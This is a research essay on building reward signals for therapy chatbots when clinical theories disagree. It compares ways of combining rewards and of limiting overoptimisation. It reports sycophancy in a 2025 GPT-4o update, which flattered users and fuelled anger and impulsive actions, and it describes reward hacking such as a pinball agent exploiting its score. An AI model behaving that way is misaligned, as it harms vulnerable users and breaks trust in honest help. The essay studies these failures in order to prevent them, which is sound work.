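*What Users Cannot See* examined whether ordinary people notice differences that clinicians consider important. The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one in its default style, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. They distinguished between soothing the person, reframing the situation by offering another way to see it, and endorsing the person's account of who or what is to blame. If the woman with depression wrote to the chatbot, saying "that sounds lonely" would soothe her, asking whether her friends might just be busy would reframe the situation, and agreeing that they have had enough of her would endorse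 her account.

Replies in the friend and therapist styles both soothed more than those in the default style. The therapist replies also reframed more, by 0.22 standard deviations, and endorsed less, by 0.10. The friend replies endorsed more, by 0.21, and reframed slightly less. Ninety-four members of the public rated replies to 30 of the posts and found the two styles about equally helpful, at 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. Even when the researchers asked them directly about endorsement, a majority of raters recognized it in only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

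A reward based on ratings like these would do little to train a model to reframe rather than endorse. The model could come to favor either one, depending on what else people liked about the replies.

It is less clear whether that would hurt anyone. The two annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so some of the "missed" cases are debatable. The public raters were judging replies to strangers and might have reacted differently if they had been in distress themselves. Nobody measured how endorsement affected people's mood, and someone who has been treated badly may need it. The worry that endorsement prolongs distress is itself a causal theory, which a CBT therapist would find especially natural.

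People also like how language models write. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) showed 150 users and 23 licensed therapists answers to questions from a public counselling site, some written by therapists and others by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive, but 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist for help. So approval of an answer, even from professionals, is different from wanting to rely on its author. The researchers say they don't know how the ratings would relate to patients' recovery.

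The questionnaire wasn't neutral between the theories either. The researchers chose qualities such as encouragement and respect because they are common factors thought to build an alliance. A developer who used those ratings as a reward would be training on a version of R2.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

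User ratings were part of the cause of sycophancy in a ChatGPT update, but probably not the whole cause. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that several training changes combined to produce the problem, and that ChatGPT's new memory feature made it worse.

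Some expert testers had noticed that something about the model was off. But according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI released the model because users responded well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product. Those tests were a poor check on the new reward because, like the reward, they mostly measured whether users liked the replies. The testers' unease turned out to be better evidence, even though they had no specific test for sycophancy. Experts may therefore be useful for vetoing bad behaviour even when they can't agree on which behaviour is best.

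Users soon complained about this extreme case. A therapy chatbot that agreed a little too readily might never attract complaints, because users would give each agreeable reply a thumbs-up right away and any harm would come later.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

A developer can record which theory each rating came from instead of merging the ratings. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start, then storing the ratings separately for each outlook. The developer could train one reward model on the choices of CBT clinicians and another on the choices of clinicians who emphasise the therapeutic relationship. Where the two models ranked replies differently, the developer would at least know that the choice of reply depended on a disputed theory.

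Training separate reward models for raters with different outlooks is difficult, partly because each model gets only a share of the ratings. A rater's stated outlook may also be a poor guide to their marks, given that all three of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists practise CBT. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters may interpret the same instructions differently without anyone recording it.

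Their own method, distributional preference learning, doesn't require knowing which standard each rater followed. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, and the range is wider for replies that raters disagree about. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. When they trained on either kind of choice alone, differences between replies accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in predicted scores. The figure fell to 53% when they trained on both together, so the method detected the conflict without any labels identifying it.

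A developer can be cautious by ranking replies by the low end of their range of estimated scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, messages designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The cautious method reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at identifying helpful replies fell only slightly, from 68% to 66%.

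In therapy, this kind of caution would favour replies that neither school strongly dislikes. This would protect patients from replies that one school considers harmful, but it could also exclude an effective technique just because the rival school objects to it. If nearly all the raters share a mistaken theory, the range will be narrow and the reward model's scores will look certain.

Jafari and colleagues also propose that the chatbot behave more cautiously, or a person step in, when experts would be likely to disagree. This makes most sense for conversations about suicide or psychosis, where a mistake could be fatal. It is less practical for everyday choices, such as whether to ask a question or offer a kind word, because a service could not call in a clinician each time.

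Someone still has to choose which outlook the chatbot follows. A crisis line can reasonably give more weight to clinicians who put safety first, but a general-purpose chatbot often can't tell whether a user is in crisis or just curious about ways to cope. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer supporters also have relevant experience, and that relying only on clinicians gives them alone the power to define a good reply.

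Letting users choose would work well for questions of value, such as how blunt they want the chatbot to be or whether they care more about feeling calmer or getting back to work, but less well for deciding which version helps more. A depressed woman who picks the sympathetic version because it appeals to her may be more willing to keep using it, which could itself help. But she can't tell any better than the two clinicians which version would leave her less depressed by spring.

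## How can one reward combine rival theories?

A developer with one reward model for each theory still needs a single number to train on. Several rules can turn two scores into one, and different rules can produce different chatbots from the same scores.

The table compares four versions of a chatbot. The numbers are invented and show each version's benefit over having no chatbot, in standard deviations.

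| Version of the chatbot | Benefit if specific ingredients cause recovery (T1) | Benefit if common factors do (T2) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict protocol | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Warm, unstructured support | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Structured and warm | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Bland compromise | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the strict protocol, users do CBT exercises and get little else. Warm, unstructured support means listening and sympathising without asking anyone to test a belief. The structured and warm version does both, each a little less thoroughly. The bland compromise offers a line of sympathy and a token question. Averaging the ratings of two rival raters can favour this kind of reply.

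The third row depends on the assumption that a chatbot can combine technique and warmth with only a modest trade-off, and the evidence on this is mixed. Tahir's scores for ACT technique and empathy rose together, though a single judge gave both scores. But the therapists in the Vanderbilt II project had more negative exchanges with patients after learning to follow a manual.

### Weighting by credence

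Let p be the developer's credence in T1, and let U₁ and U₂ be the benefits in the two columns. The expected benefit of a policy π is then

p × U₁(π) + (1 − p) × U₂(π).

This comes to 0.1 + 0.5p for the strict protocol and 0.6 − 0.5p for warm support. The structured and warm version gives 0.45 and the bland compromise 0.2, whatever p is. The strict protocol is best if p is above 0.7, warm support is best if p is below 0.3, and the structured and warm version is best in between. Two developers who put p at 0.35 and 0.65 would disagree about which theory is probably true, but both would build the structured and warm version.

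That agreement depends on how good the combination is. If it gave only 0.40 under each theory, it would be best only for credences between 0.4 and 0.6. If it gave less than 0.35, it would never be best, because one of the two specialised versions always has an expected value of at least 0.35.

A simpler rule is to train on whichever theory has the highest credence. At a credence of 51% in T1, this rule selects the strict protocol, with an expected benefit of about 0.36, over another option with 0.45. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out another weakness: the choice depends on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose a developer has a credence of 30% in CBT's techniques, 30% in ACT's and 40% in common factors. The rule selects common factors, although the developer thinks that specific ingredients are probably what matters. Credence weighting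 adds the shares for CBT and ACT wherever the two therapies recommend the same reply.

Credence weighting requires an estimate of the benefit in every cell of the table, and a credence based on the evidence rather than on how many raters favor each theory. It also assumes that the list of theories is complete. The formula still works if each theory is true of some patients. If 40% of patients respond as T1 predicts and 60% as T2 predicts, setting p to 0.4 gives the average benefit.

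### Preparing for the worst case

A developer who doesn't trust any credence can look at how each version would do if the theory least favourable to it were true, and choose the version that does best on that test:

maximise, over policies π, the smaller of U₁(π) and U₂(π).

The smaller numbers are 0.1 for the strict protocol, 0.1 for warm support, 0.45 for the structured and warm version and 0.2 for the bland compromise. The structured and warm version again ranks first, this time without any credences.

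*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies this rule to language models to serve groups with different preferences. It argues that training on a single reward model ignores minority preferences. That is a good argument when the groups want different things, because each group deserves consideration. The argument doesn't extend to rival theories of recovery, because patients gain nothing from fair treatment of a false theory.

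Suppose that nobody manages to build the structured and warm version. The worst-case rule then selects the bland compromise, whose worst-case benefit is 0.2. But the bland compromise never has the highest expected benefit, whatever credence the developer gives each theory, because the better of the strict protocol and warm support always has an expected benefit of at least 0.35. The developer could instead give a random half of users the strict protocol and the other half warm support. The average benefit would then be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 under both T1 and T2, so this beats the bland compromise whichever theory is true. The developer could also learn from comparing the two groups.

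The worst-case rule leads to this mistake only if the developer leaves out mixtures. If mixtures are included, the rule would select the even split. The split has to be between users, because a chatbot that switched at random between technique and sympathy within a conversation might do neither properly and end up as the bland compromise.

Mixtures don't solve the worst-case rule's other problem, which is that it ignores evidence. If trials raised the credence in T1 to 95%, the strict protocol would have an expected benefit of 0.575, but the rule would still select the structured and warm version, with 0.45. Some developers might accept that loss in exchange for protection against the worst case. The rule also counts an outlandish theory as much as a plausible one, which is harder to accept. If a developer added a third theory, with a credence of 1%, under which the bland compromise gives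 0.2 and everything else gives nothing, the rule would select the bland compromise, while the credence-weighted results would hardly change. The developer therefore has to decide which theories are plausible enough to include, and this is a judgement about credence.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) suggests a shortcut, which is to train only on the reward model that is hardest to satisfy. This works if the resulting policy scores at least as high on the other reward models. The example in the table doesn't meet this condition, because training on either theory alone gives a specialised version with a worst case of 0.1.

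### When the scores use different scales

Both columns of the table use the same unit, but actual rewards don't. Ethicists face a harder version of this problem when they are unsure which moral theory is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained software agents to act on a mixture of moral theories in simple simulated dilemmas. They warn that if one theory's values are in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", a weighted sum will give the second theory far too much influence. They also doubt that some moral theories share a common scale.

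T1 and T2 share a common scale, because both predict how depressed the woman will be by spring. But the rewards available during training, such as a CTRS score for technique and a simulated user's emotion score for the relationship, are not measured in PHQ-9 points.

As the marks for the warm and questioning replies showed, the score that varies most has the most influence on a plain sum. Suppose technique scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and warmth scores one of 0.05, and the two are unrelated. Technique then accounts for 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0025), or 94%, of the variance in the sum. The developer has given the theories equal weight but is training almost entirely on T1. In a similar example, *CorrGRPO* (2026) attributes about 91% of the variance of a total to one of its three rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), a study of turning music into computer programs, also notes that giving each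 reward a substantial weight does not prevent this problem.

Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, trained a counselling system on a sum of this kind. One part of the reward, which resembles R2, rises as a simulated client's mood improves. The other, which resembles R1, rises as the conversation moves through the stages of a CBT session. The mood score also reflects CBT's account of distress, because the simulated client's cooperation and feelings depend on a CBT diagram of the client's beliefs. Adding two rewards gives little protection against a theory being wrong if both rewards come from that theory.

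A common remedy for unequal scales is to rescale each reward before adding. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares replies to the same message. For each reward, it measures how far a reply's score is from the average, divides by the standard deviation, and then adds the results. This also fixes a fault in ordinary GRPO. Suppose training compares two replies, and one meets neither of two goals. Ordinary GRPO gives the other reply a training signal of 0.71 whether it meets one goal or both. With separate rescaling, the signal is 0.71 for one goal and 1.41 for both. A developer who wants a chatbot to be both structured and warm needs that difference, because otherwise a reply that satisfies both theories may get no stronger a signal than a reply that satisfies one.

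But rewards with equal spread may not be equally important. Suppose four replies score 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81 for warmth, and 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 for technique. After rescaling, a trivial 0.01 difference in warmth counts as much as a 0.6 difference in technique.

Rescaling also lets a reply that nobody would choose affect the choice between the others. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated this by adding a "doomsday" option to a dilemma, and the same can happen with a chatbot. With the benefits in the table and a credence of 40% in T1, the warm reply beats the strict one, with or without rescaling. Adding a cruel reply worth 0 under T1 and −2 under T2 raises the standard deviation of the T2 column from 0.25 to 1.13, but that of the T1 column only to 0.26. The strict reply is better by 0.5 under T1, and the warm reply is better by 0.5 under T2. After rescaling and weighting by credence, these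 differences become 0.76 in favour of the strict reply and 0.27 in favour of the warm one, so the strict reply wins. In training, a single cruel reply in a batch could therefore make the chatbot less warm.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several ways of rescaling moral theories and tentatively recommends equalising their variance. It favours rescaling across all the decisions someone might face, since rescaling for each decision separately can lead to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. For a chatbot, this would mean fixing the scale of each reward once, from a large and varied sample of conversations, so that small differences in warmth stay small.

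Since T1 and T2 predict the same outcome, a developer can also try to convert each score into benefit. Suppose that if T1 is true, going from the bottom to the top of the technique scale lowers PHQ-9 scores by 7 points, and that if T2 is true, the same change in warmth lowers them by 3. The reward would be

p × 7 × R1 + (1 − p) × 3 × R2.

At a credence of 50%, technique gets more than twice the weight of warmth, because more is at stake if T1 is true. The 7 and the 3 would have to come from trials and would be uncertain, but other people could see and dispute them. In a plain sum, the weights depend on how widely each score happens to vary. The worst-case rule needs the same conversion. If the judge of technique rarely gives more than 0.6 and simulated users often report 0.8, technique will nearly always have the lower score, and the chatbot will learn little besides technique.

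### Empathy and safety in one model

Researchers have already trained a therapy chatbot on several goals at once. For *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years. Empathy was the highest priority for 63% of them. The researchers then had GPT-5 play patients with the characteristics and preferences of 100 of these people and rank replies to posts from mental health forums. They used the rankings to train a small language model in several ways.

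The table shows how often each version won when GPT-5, playing 50 other patients, compared it with the rest on 600 new posts.

| What the researchers trained on | Wins for empathy | Wins for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety, with equal weight | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Each separately, then merging the two models | 52.5% | 58.4% |

Adding safety to the reward lowered empathy by 16 percentage points and raised safety by about 15. Merging two trained models did worse on both measures than training one model on both goals, so combining the goals before training seems worthwhile.

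The safety benefit shrank when Beikzadeh and colleagues added more goals. The version trained on empathy and safety won 69.8% of safety comparisons against the original model and lost 29.7%. Versions trained on safety and four or five other criteria won between 51.8% and 53.7%, compared with 46.8% for the original model, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the training pressure being spread over more goals.

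This matters for hedging because the number of criteria listed for a theory can implicitly set how much credence the reward gives it. The five criteria besides safety were empathy, active listening, trust, respect for autonomy and support for changes that patients want to make themselves, most of which a supporter of common factors would choose. If a developer added one criterion for CBT technique and weighted all seven equally, T1 would get a seventh of the reward however strong the evidence for it. It would be better to divide the weight between the theories first, and then each theory's share among its criteria.

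Six clinicians also compared the version trained on all six criteria with the original model on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the trained model overall on 64 posts, but the clinicians agreed little with one another. Kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement, was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference. Kappa can be low because most answers fall into one category, so these figures may exaggerate the disagreement. Still, such low agreement about which reply is safer makes a reward for safety hard to trust.

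Beikzadeh and colleagues balanced what patients prefer against what clinical practice requires. Their experiment shows that training can trade one goal against another fairly predictably when there are only two. It doesn't test what causes recovery, because they did not measure anyone's symptoms and none of their criteria was a CBT technique.

### Setting a floor

Beikzadeh and colleagues write that safety must remain a hard constraint, but they trained it as one term in a weighted sum, where a gain in empathy can offset a loss of safety. A floor prevents this. The developer maximises one goal and requires a minimum of the other:

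maximise U₁(π), subject to U₂(π) ≥ c.

With c at 0.4, this selects the structured and warm version. At 0.5, only warm support qualifies, and at 0.05 it selects the strict protocol. So moving the floor has much the same effect as changing the credence, except that the developer never has to state or defend a credence. The result also depends on which goal the developer maximises. Maximising T2 with a floor of 0.05 under T1 would select warm support.

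A floor can also lead to the bland compromise. Suppose the structured and warm version is unavailable and the floor c is 0.15. The strict protocol falls short of the floor, and warm support clears it but gives only 0.1 under T1, so the bland compromise wins with 0.2. Giving 90% of users the strict protocol and 10% warm support again does better, with an average benefit of exactly 0.15 under T2 and 0.55 under T1. But the floor then applies only to the average, and if T2 is true, nine users in ten get only 0.1. A floor for handling suicidal users therefore has to apply to every conversation.

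A developer can set a floor during training by withholding one reward until another reaches a threshold. Liu and colleagues recommend this when one goal is much easier than the other, because a model tends to pursue the easier goal almost regardless of how the rewards are weighted. In their experiments, making the easier goal's reward conditional on the harder goal's improved performance on the harder goal more than increasing its weight did. Technique is probably the harder goal for a therapy chatbot, because *TherapyGym*'s untrained model did so poorly at it. The developer could reward warmth only in conversations where technique scores at least 0.5. The same rule applied to single replies would give the chatbot no credit for a reply that only comforts someone in tears.

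Thresholds also magnify the effect of a judge's errors. If the threshold is 0.5 and the judge is often wrong by 0.1, many conversations near the threshold will gain or lose the whole conditional reward by chance. Floors make most sense where falling below them is very harmful, exceeding them adds little benefit, and a judge can reliably tell which has happened. Missed emergencies and medication advice fit these conditions better than guided discovery does. In *TherapyGym*, a floor would mean giving no reward to a dialogue in which the chatbot ignored a crisis, instead of subtracting 0.1.

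### Rewarding only what both theories endorse

Another cautious approach is to treat reply y as better than reply z only if both theories rank it higher:

R1(y) > R1(z) and R2(y) > R2(z).

This method doesn't need credences or a common scale, because it uses only the order in which each theory ranks the replies. It is also hard to object to, since supporters of both theories would approve of every change that training made.

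Training only on the pairs where the theories agree leaves most of the interesting choices open. The theories agree on only one of the six pairs of versions in the benefit table, ranking the structured and warm version above the bland compromise. The two clinicians agree on three of the six pairs of sampled replies to the woman who had cancelled on her friends, and all three pairs include a reply telling her to cheer up. Training on the agreed pairs would remove the worst replies but give no guidance on whether to sympathise or ask for evidence.

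In practice, training would still change the chatbot's answers to those questions. Like the reward models trained on PsyCoPref, a reward model trained only on the agreed pairs would still score the disputed replies, perhaps by an accidental feature such as length. To prevent this, the developer would have to identify the disputed comparisons and leave them out of training.

A looser version rewards any reply that meets a threshold score under both theories. With a threshold of 0.4, only the structured and warm reply qualifies. With a threshold of 0.15, the bland compromise also qualifies and earns the same reward. If the compromise is easier to learn, training will probably produce it.

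Supporters of both theories can agree that something helps a patient and still be wrong. For example, one side might endorse a long explanation of her trouble because it prepares her for the therapist's techniques, and the other because it gives her hope, but the explanation might do nothing for her.

### Bargaining between theories

Some philosophers imagine moral theories as parties that negotiate. Newberry and Ord describe a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates make deals and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. An option backed by a minority therefore has some chance of winning, which gives the majority a reason to offer concessions.

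With the table's values and a credence of 50% in each theory, a vote without a deal would give the strict protocol and warm support equal chances of winning, for an expected value of 0.35 to each side. Both sides would gain by agreeing on the structured and warm version, at 0.45, but neither would accept the bland compromise, at 0.2. At a credence of 80% in T1, its delegates would expect 0.5 from the vote and no longer accept 0.45. Both sides would accept the structured and warm version only at a credence in T1 between 30% and 70%, the same range as under credence weighting.

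The outcome depends heavily on the voting rules. Ecoffet and Lehman gave each theory a budget of votes that could be distributed freely. In a dilemma with a middle option that was tolerable under both theories, the agent almost never chose it, because putting all of a theory's votes on its top option gave the best result by that theory's standards. Under these rules, the chatbot would either follow the strict protocol or offer warm support, depending on which theory had the higher credence.

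Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the negotiations with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. For two theories, it selects the option with the highest value of

(U₁ − d₁)^p × (U₂ − d₂)^(1−p),

where d₁ and d₂ are what each side would get if the negotiations failed. Because the formula multiplies the two gains, an option that gives one side nothing scores zero. It also needs no common scale, since doubling all the numbers in one column changes every option's score by the same factor.

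But bargaining does need a value for failure to agree, and theories don't negotiate, so no fact determines what would happen if they failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. One is the worst result each theory could get from the available options, which is 0.1 in the table. Another is the result of doing nothing, which is 0 and here means having no chatbot. The table shows the scores for a credence of 50%.

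| Option | Score if failure is worth 0.1 | Score if failure is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict protocol | 0 | 0.24 |
| Warm, unstructured support | 0 | 0.24 |
| Structured and warm | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Bland compromise | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Even split of users between the first two | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The structured and warm version scores highest in both columns. If that version is unavailable and the developer doesn't consider splitting users, the bland compromise scores highest when failure is worth 0.1 but not when it is worth 0.

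Newberry and Ord see it as an advantage that some parliaments can choose an option like the bland compromise, which credence weighting never chooses. They reason that each extreme might be barely acceptable under one of the moral theories, so a mediocre option acceptable under both would be more appropriate. This argument has some appeal when the dispute is about right and wrong. But when the dispute is about what relieves depression, the choice affects patients, who would be better off on average with the coin toss.

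Bargaining does respond more gradually to the evidence. Credence weighting gives every user the strict protocol once the credence in T1 passes 0.7. If failing to agree is worth 0.1, the bargaining formula gives only two thirds of users the strict protocol at a credence of 0.9, and the rest get the structured and warm version. Compared with giving everyone the strict protocol, this split lowers the expected benefit from 0.55 to 0.52, but raises the average benefit from 0.1 to about 0.22 if T2 is true.

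The result also depends on how much the parties negotiate about at once. Suppose a supporter of common factors cares mostly about how a conversation opens, and a supporter of specific ingredients cares mostly about what follows. If they bargain over the whole conversation, they can agree on a warm opening followed by a careful look at the woman's belief about her friends, which is nearly ideal for both. If they bargain over each part separately, they have nothing to trade, and the result under the formula is a coin toss for each part. A developer who scores single replies could miss the structured and warm version for the same reason. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this dependence a serious flaw, because any way of dividing up the decisions is somewhat arbitrary, and considering all of them together is impractical.

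They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of credence weighting. The main point in favor of bargaining is that it is less likely to let a theory with a tiny credence and enormous stakes determine the choice. This danger is smaller with depression scores, which can fall only so far, than with moral theories. A developer choosing between T1 and T2 also has less need for a method that avoids comparing theories, because trials can estimate how many PHQ-9 points are at stake under each.

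## How hard should a doubtful reward be optimised?

Whichever rule a developer uses to combine the theories, the resulting reward may still be wrong. Optimising such a reward can help at first and do harm later, so the developer also has to decide how far to optimise it. Most methods for limiting optimisation keep the chatbot's behaviour close to that of the model it started from, so they are only as safe as that model.

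### Staying close to the starting model

Developers usually measure how far training has moved a model by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each reply the trained model gives, they work out how many times likelier it has become, take the logarithm, and average over replies. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the usual aim of training as maximising

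average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model.

The larger λ is, the closer the model stays to the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to the four replies to the woman who had cancelled on her friends, using invented starting probabilities and the CBT clinician's scores as the reward.

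| | Sympathy | Question about evidence | Sleep and exercise tips | "Cheer up" | KL | CBT clinician's average | Other clinician's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 5% | 25% | 10% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| λ = 0.5 | 53% | 15% | 27% | 5% | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| λ = 0.2 | 29% | 49% | 20% | 1% | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| λ = 0.1 | 3% | 94% | 3% | 0% | 2.61 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

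Errors in the reward grow in the same way. If the CBT clinician overrates the question by 0.3, training makes it 1.8 times too likely relative to the other replies when λ is 0.5, and 20 times too likely when λ is 0.1.

A developer can estimate the last column before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the change in any second score equals its covariance with e^(r/λ) divided by the average of e^(r/λ), both taken over the starting model's replies. In their tests, fewer than 1,000 replies per message were usually enough to estimate the reward gain. A developer could therefore estimate how much training on R1 would lower R2 and choose λ accordingly.

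Actual training is less efficient than this ideal. In experiments with models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, GRPO and two other training algorithms gained much less reward than the theoretical limit for the same KL divergence. Picking the best of many replies came close to the limit, but at the far end of the range it took almost 10,000 replies per message.

The KL penalty limits good changes as much as bad ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that, at a given distance from the starting model, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

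*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if extreme errors in the reward are common enough, a model can earn a very high score with almost no KL divergence while providing no benefit. CTRS marks stop at 6, which rules out that case. But according to the paper, a KL penalty may also fail when the errors are not independent of the true reward. A reward based on a wrong theory has errors of this kind, because it scores helpful replies too low.

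The training objective in Huang and colleagues' *TherapyGym* has no KL penalty. It limits how much each update can gain by changing the model, but 280 small updates can still add up to a large change.

### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop if the developer can say how wrong the proxy might be. They treat the proxy and the true reward as directions in the space of possible behaviour, with an angle of at most θ between them. At 0° the two rank every policy alike. Training should stop when

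rise in proxy reward ÷ change in behaviour < sin θ × the fastest possible rate.

Gains tend to come quickly at first and then slow down. Once they fall below this rate, further training would lower at least one reward that could be the true one.

The researchers ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. In 19.3% of the tests, the true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the developer sets θ too low, the rule may give no protection.

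In therapy, the angle θ is probably large. Its cosine behaves roughly like a correlation, so the correlation of 0.17 between competence and outcome would correspond to about 80°. The sine of that angle is 0.985, so the rule would stop training as soon as progress slowed by 1.5%. A developer who insists on a guarantee would therefore hardly train at all, and to train further they would have to act on a credence and accept some risk of harm.

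### Choosing at random among the better replies

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a method called quantilisation, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed. The system ranks ordinary actions by their score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If D(y) is the ordinary probability of reply y, its new probability is

D(y)/q if y is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

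With q at 10%, no reply becomes more than ten times as likely as before. If ordinary conversations seriously harm one user in 10,000, the new ones will harm at most one in 1,000, even if the score favours exactly the harmful conversations. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

If rewards follow a bell curve, picking the highest-scoring of 16 replies raises the reward by an average of 1.77 standard deviations, but it can make a harmful reply up to 16 times as likely. Picking at random from the top 10% of replies raises the reward by almost as much, an average of 1.75 standard deviations, and can make a harmful reply at most ten times as likely.

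The limit weakens when the system makes many choices in a row. If a chatbot picks each of five replies from the top 10%, a particular sequence of five can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely. Ranking whole conversations avoids this, but it requires repeating the same conversation many times, which only simulated patients can do.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilisation on three simple control tasks and games with flawed scores. In one, a pinball game, an ordinary optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. Quantilisers that learned from people's play did better than full optimisation on all three tasks, but worse than simply imitating those people on two of them.

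Carey also shows that quantilisation offers the best guarantee if the score can overrate behaviour without limit but underrate it only by a limited amount. In the reverse case, imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee. A technique score that ignores the value of sympathy underrates sympathetic replies, so quantilisation is less clearly suitable for R1 than the pinball example suggests.

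### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Another way to limit reliance on a reward is to train several reward models and distrust replies on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same labels, with only the random starting points and the order of the data differing. They compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R₅ (here, five copies of one reward):

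- the mean of the five;
- the lowest of the five, which resembles the worst-case choice between theories but applies to each reply;
- the mean − c × the variance, where c sets the size of the penalty.

The chatbot had 1.4 billion parameters, and a larger reward model of 7 billion stood in for true preferences. The researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among raters. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 replies, true reward did not decline with the two cautious methods, but it did with the mean. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods needed a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.01 to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

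Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They built ensembles of five reward models, ranging from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Summaries picked from many candidates using a single 3-billion-parameter model beat the original system's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble raised this to 87.3% if its members shared their initial general training, and to 90% if each was trained from scratch.

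But all the reward models made some of the same mistakes. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so penalising disagreement could not prevent them.

By 2026 ensembles were still the main way to measure uncertainty in reward models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), and their members usually differed only in random seed or in the part of the data they were trained on. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten scores per reply. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method that trains directly on people's choices.

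Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as such an ensemble grows, the result of training on it approaches that of training on the average reward model of that kind, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. A bigger ensemble therefore brings the developer closer to the truth if the average model is right, but it can't remove a bias that every member shares.

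*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on a fixed dataset makes reasoning models exploit errors in the reward more when they later train on their own new replies. It attributes this partly to the later stage maximising the mean score from an ensemble of reward models, which a reply can raise by exploiting errors in only some of them.

### Three judges from one school, or one from each

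Huang and colleagues had language models from three companies score 30 dialogues from the untrained chatbot and 30 from the trained one, using the same CTRS instructions. The average score rose from 0.19 to 0.59 with one judge, 0.44 to 0.76 with another and 0.31 to 0.79 with the third. This is good evidence that training improved what the CTRS measures, but the judges would have agreed just as well even if nothing on the CTRS helped patients.

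An ensemble like this one measures statistical uncertainty, which is how much the score depends on the choice of judge, the sample of labels or the random seed. A developer who wants to measure uncertainty about the cause of recovery needs judges based on different theories of recovery. The table compares the two kinds of ensemble using invented marks. The penalised score is the mean mark minus the standard deviation, one of the rules that Eisenstein and colleagues tried.

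| Reply | Three CBT judges | Penalised score | CBT, ACT and common-factors judges | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.21 |
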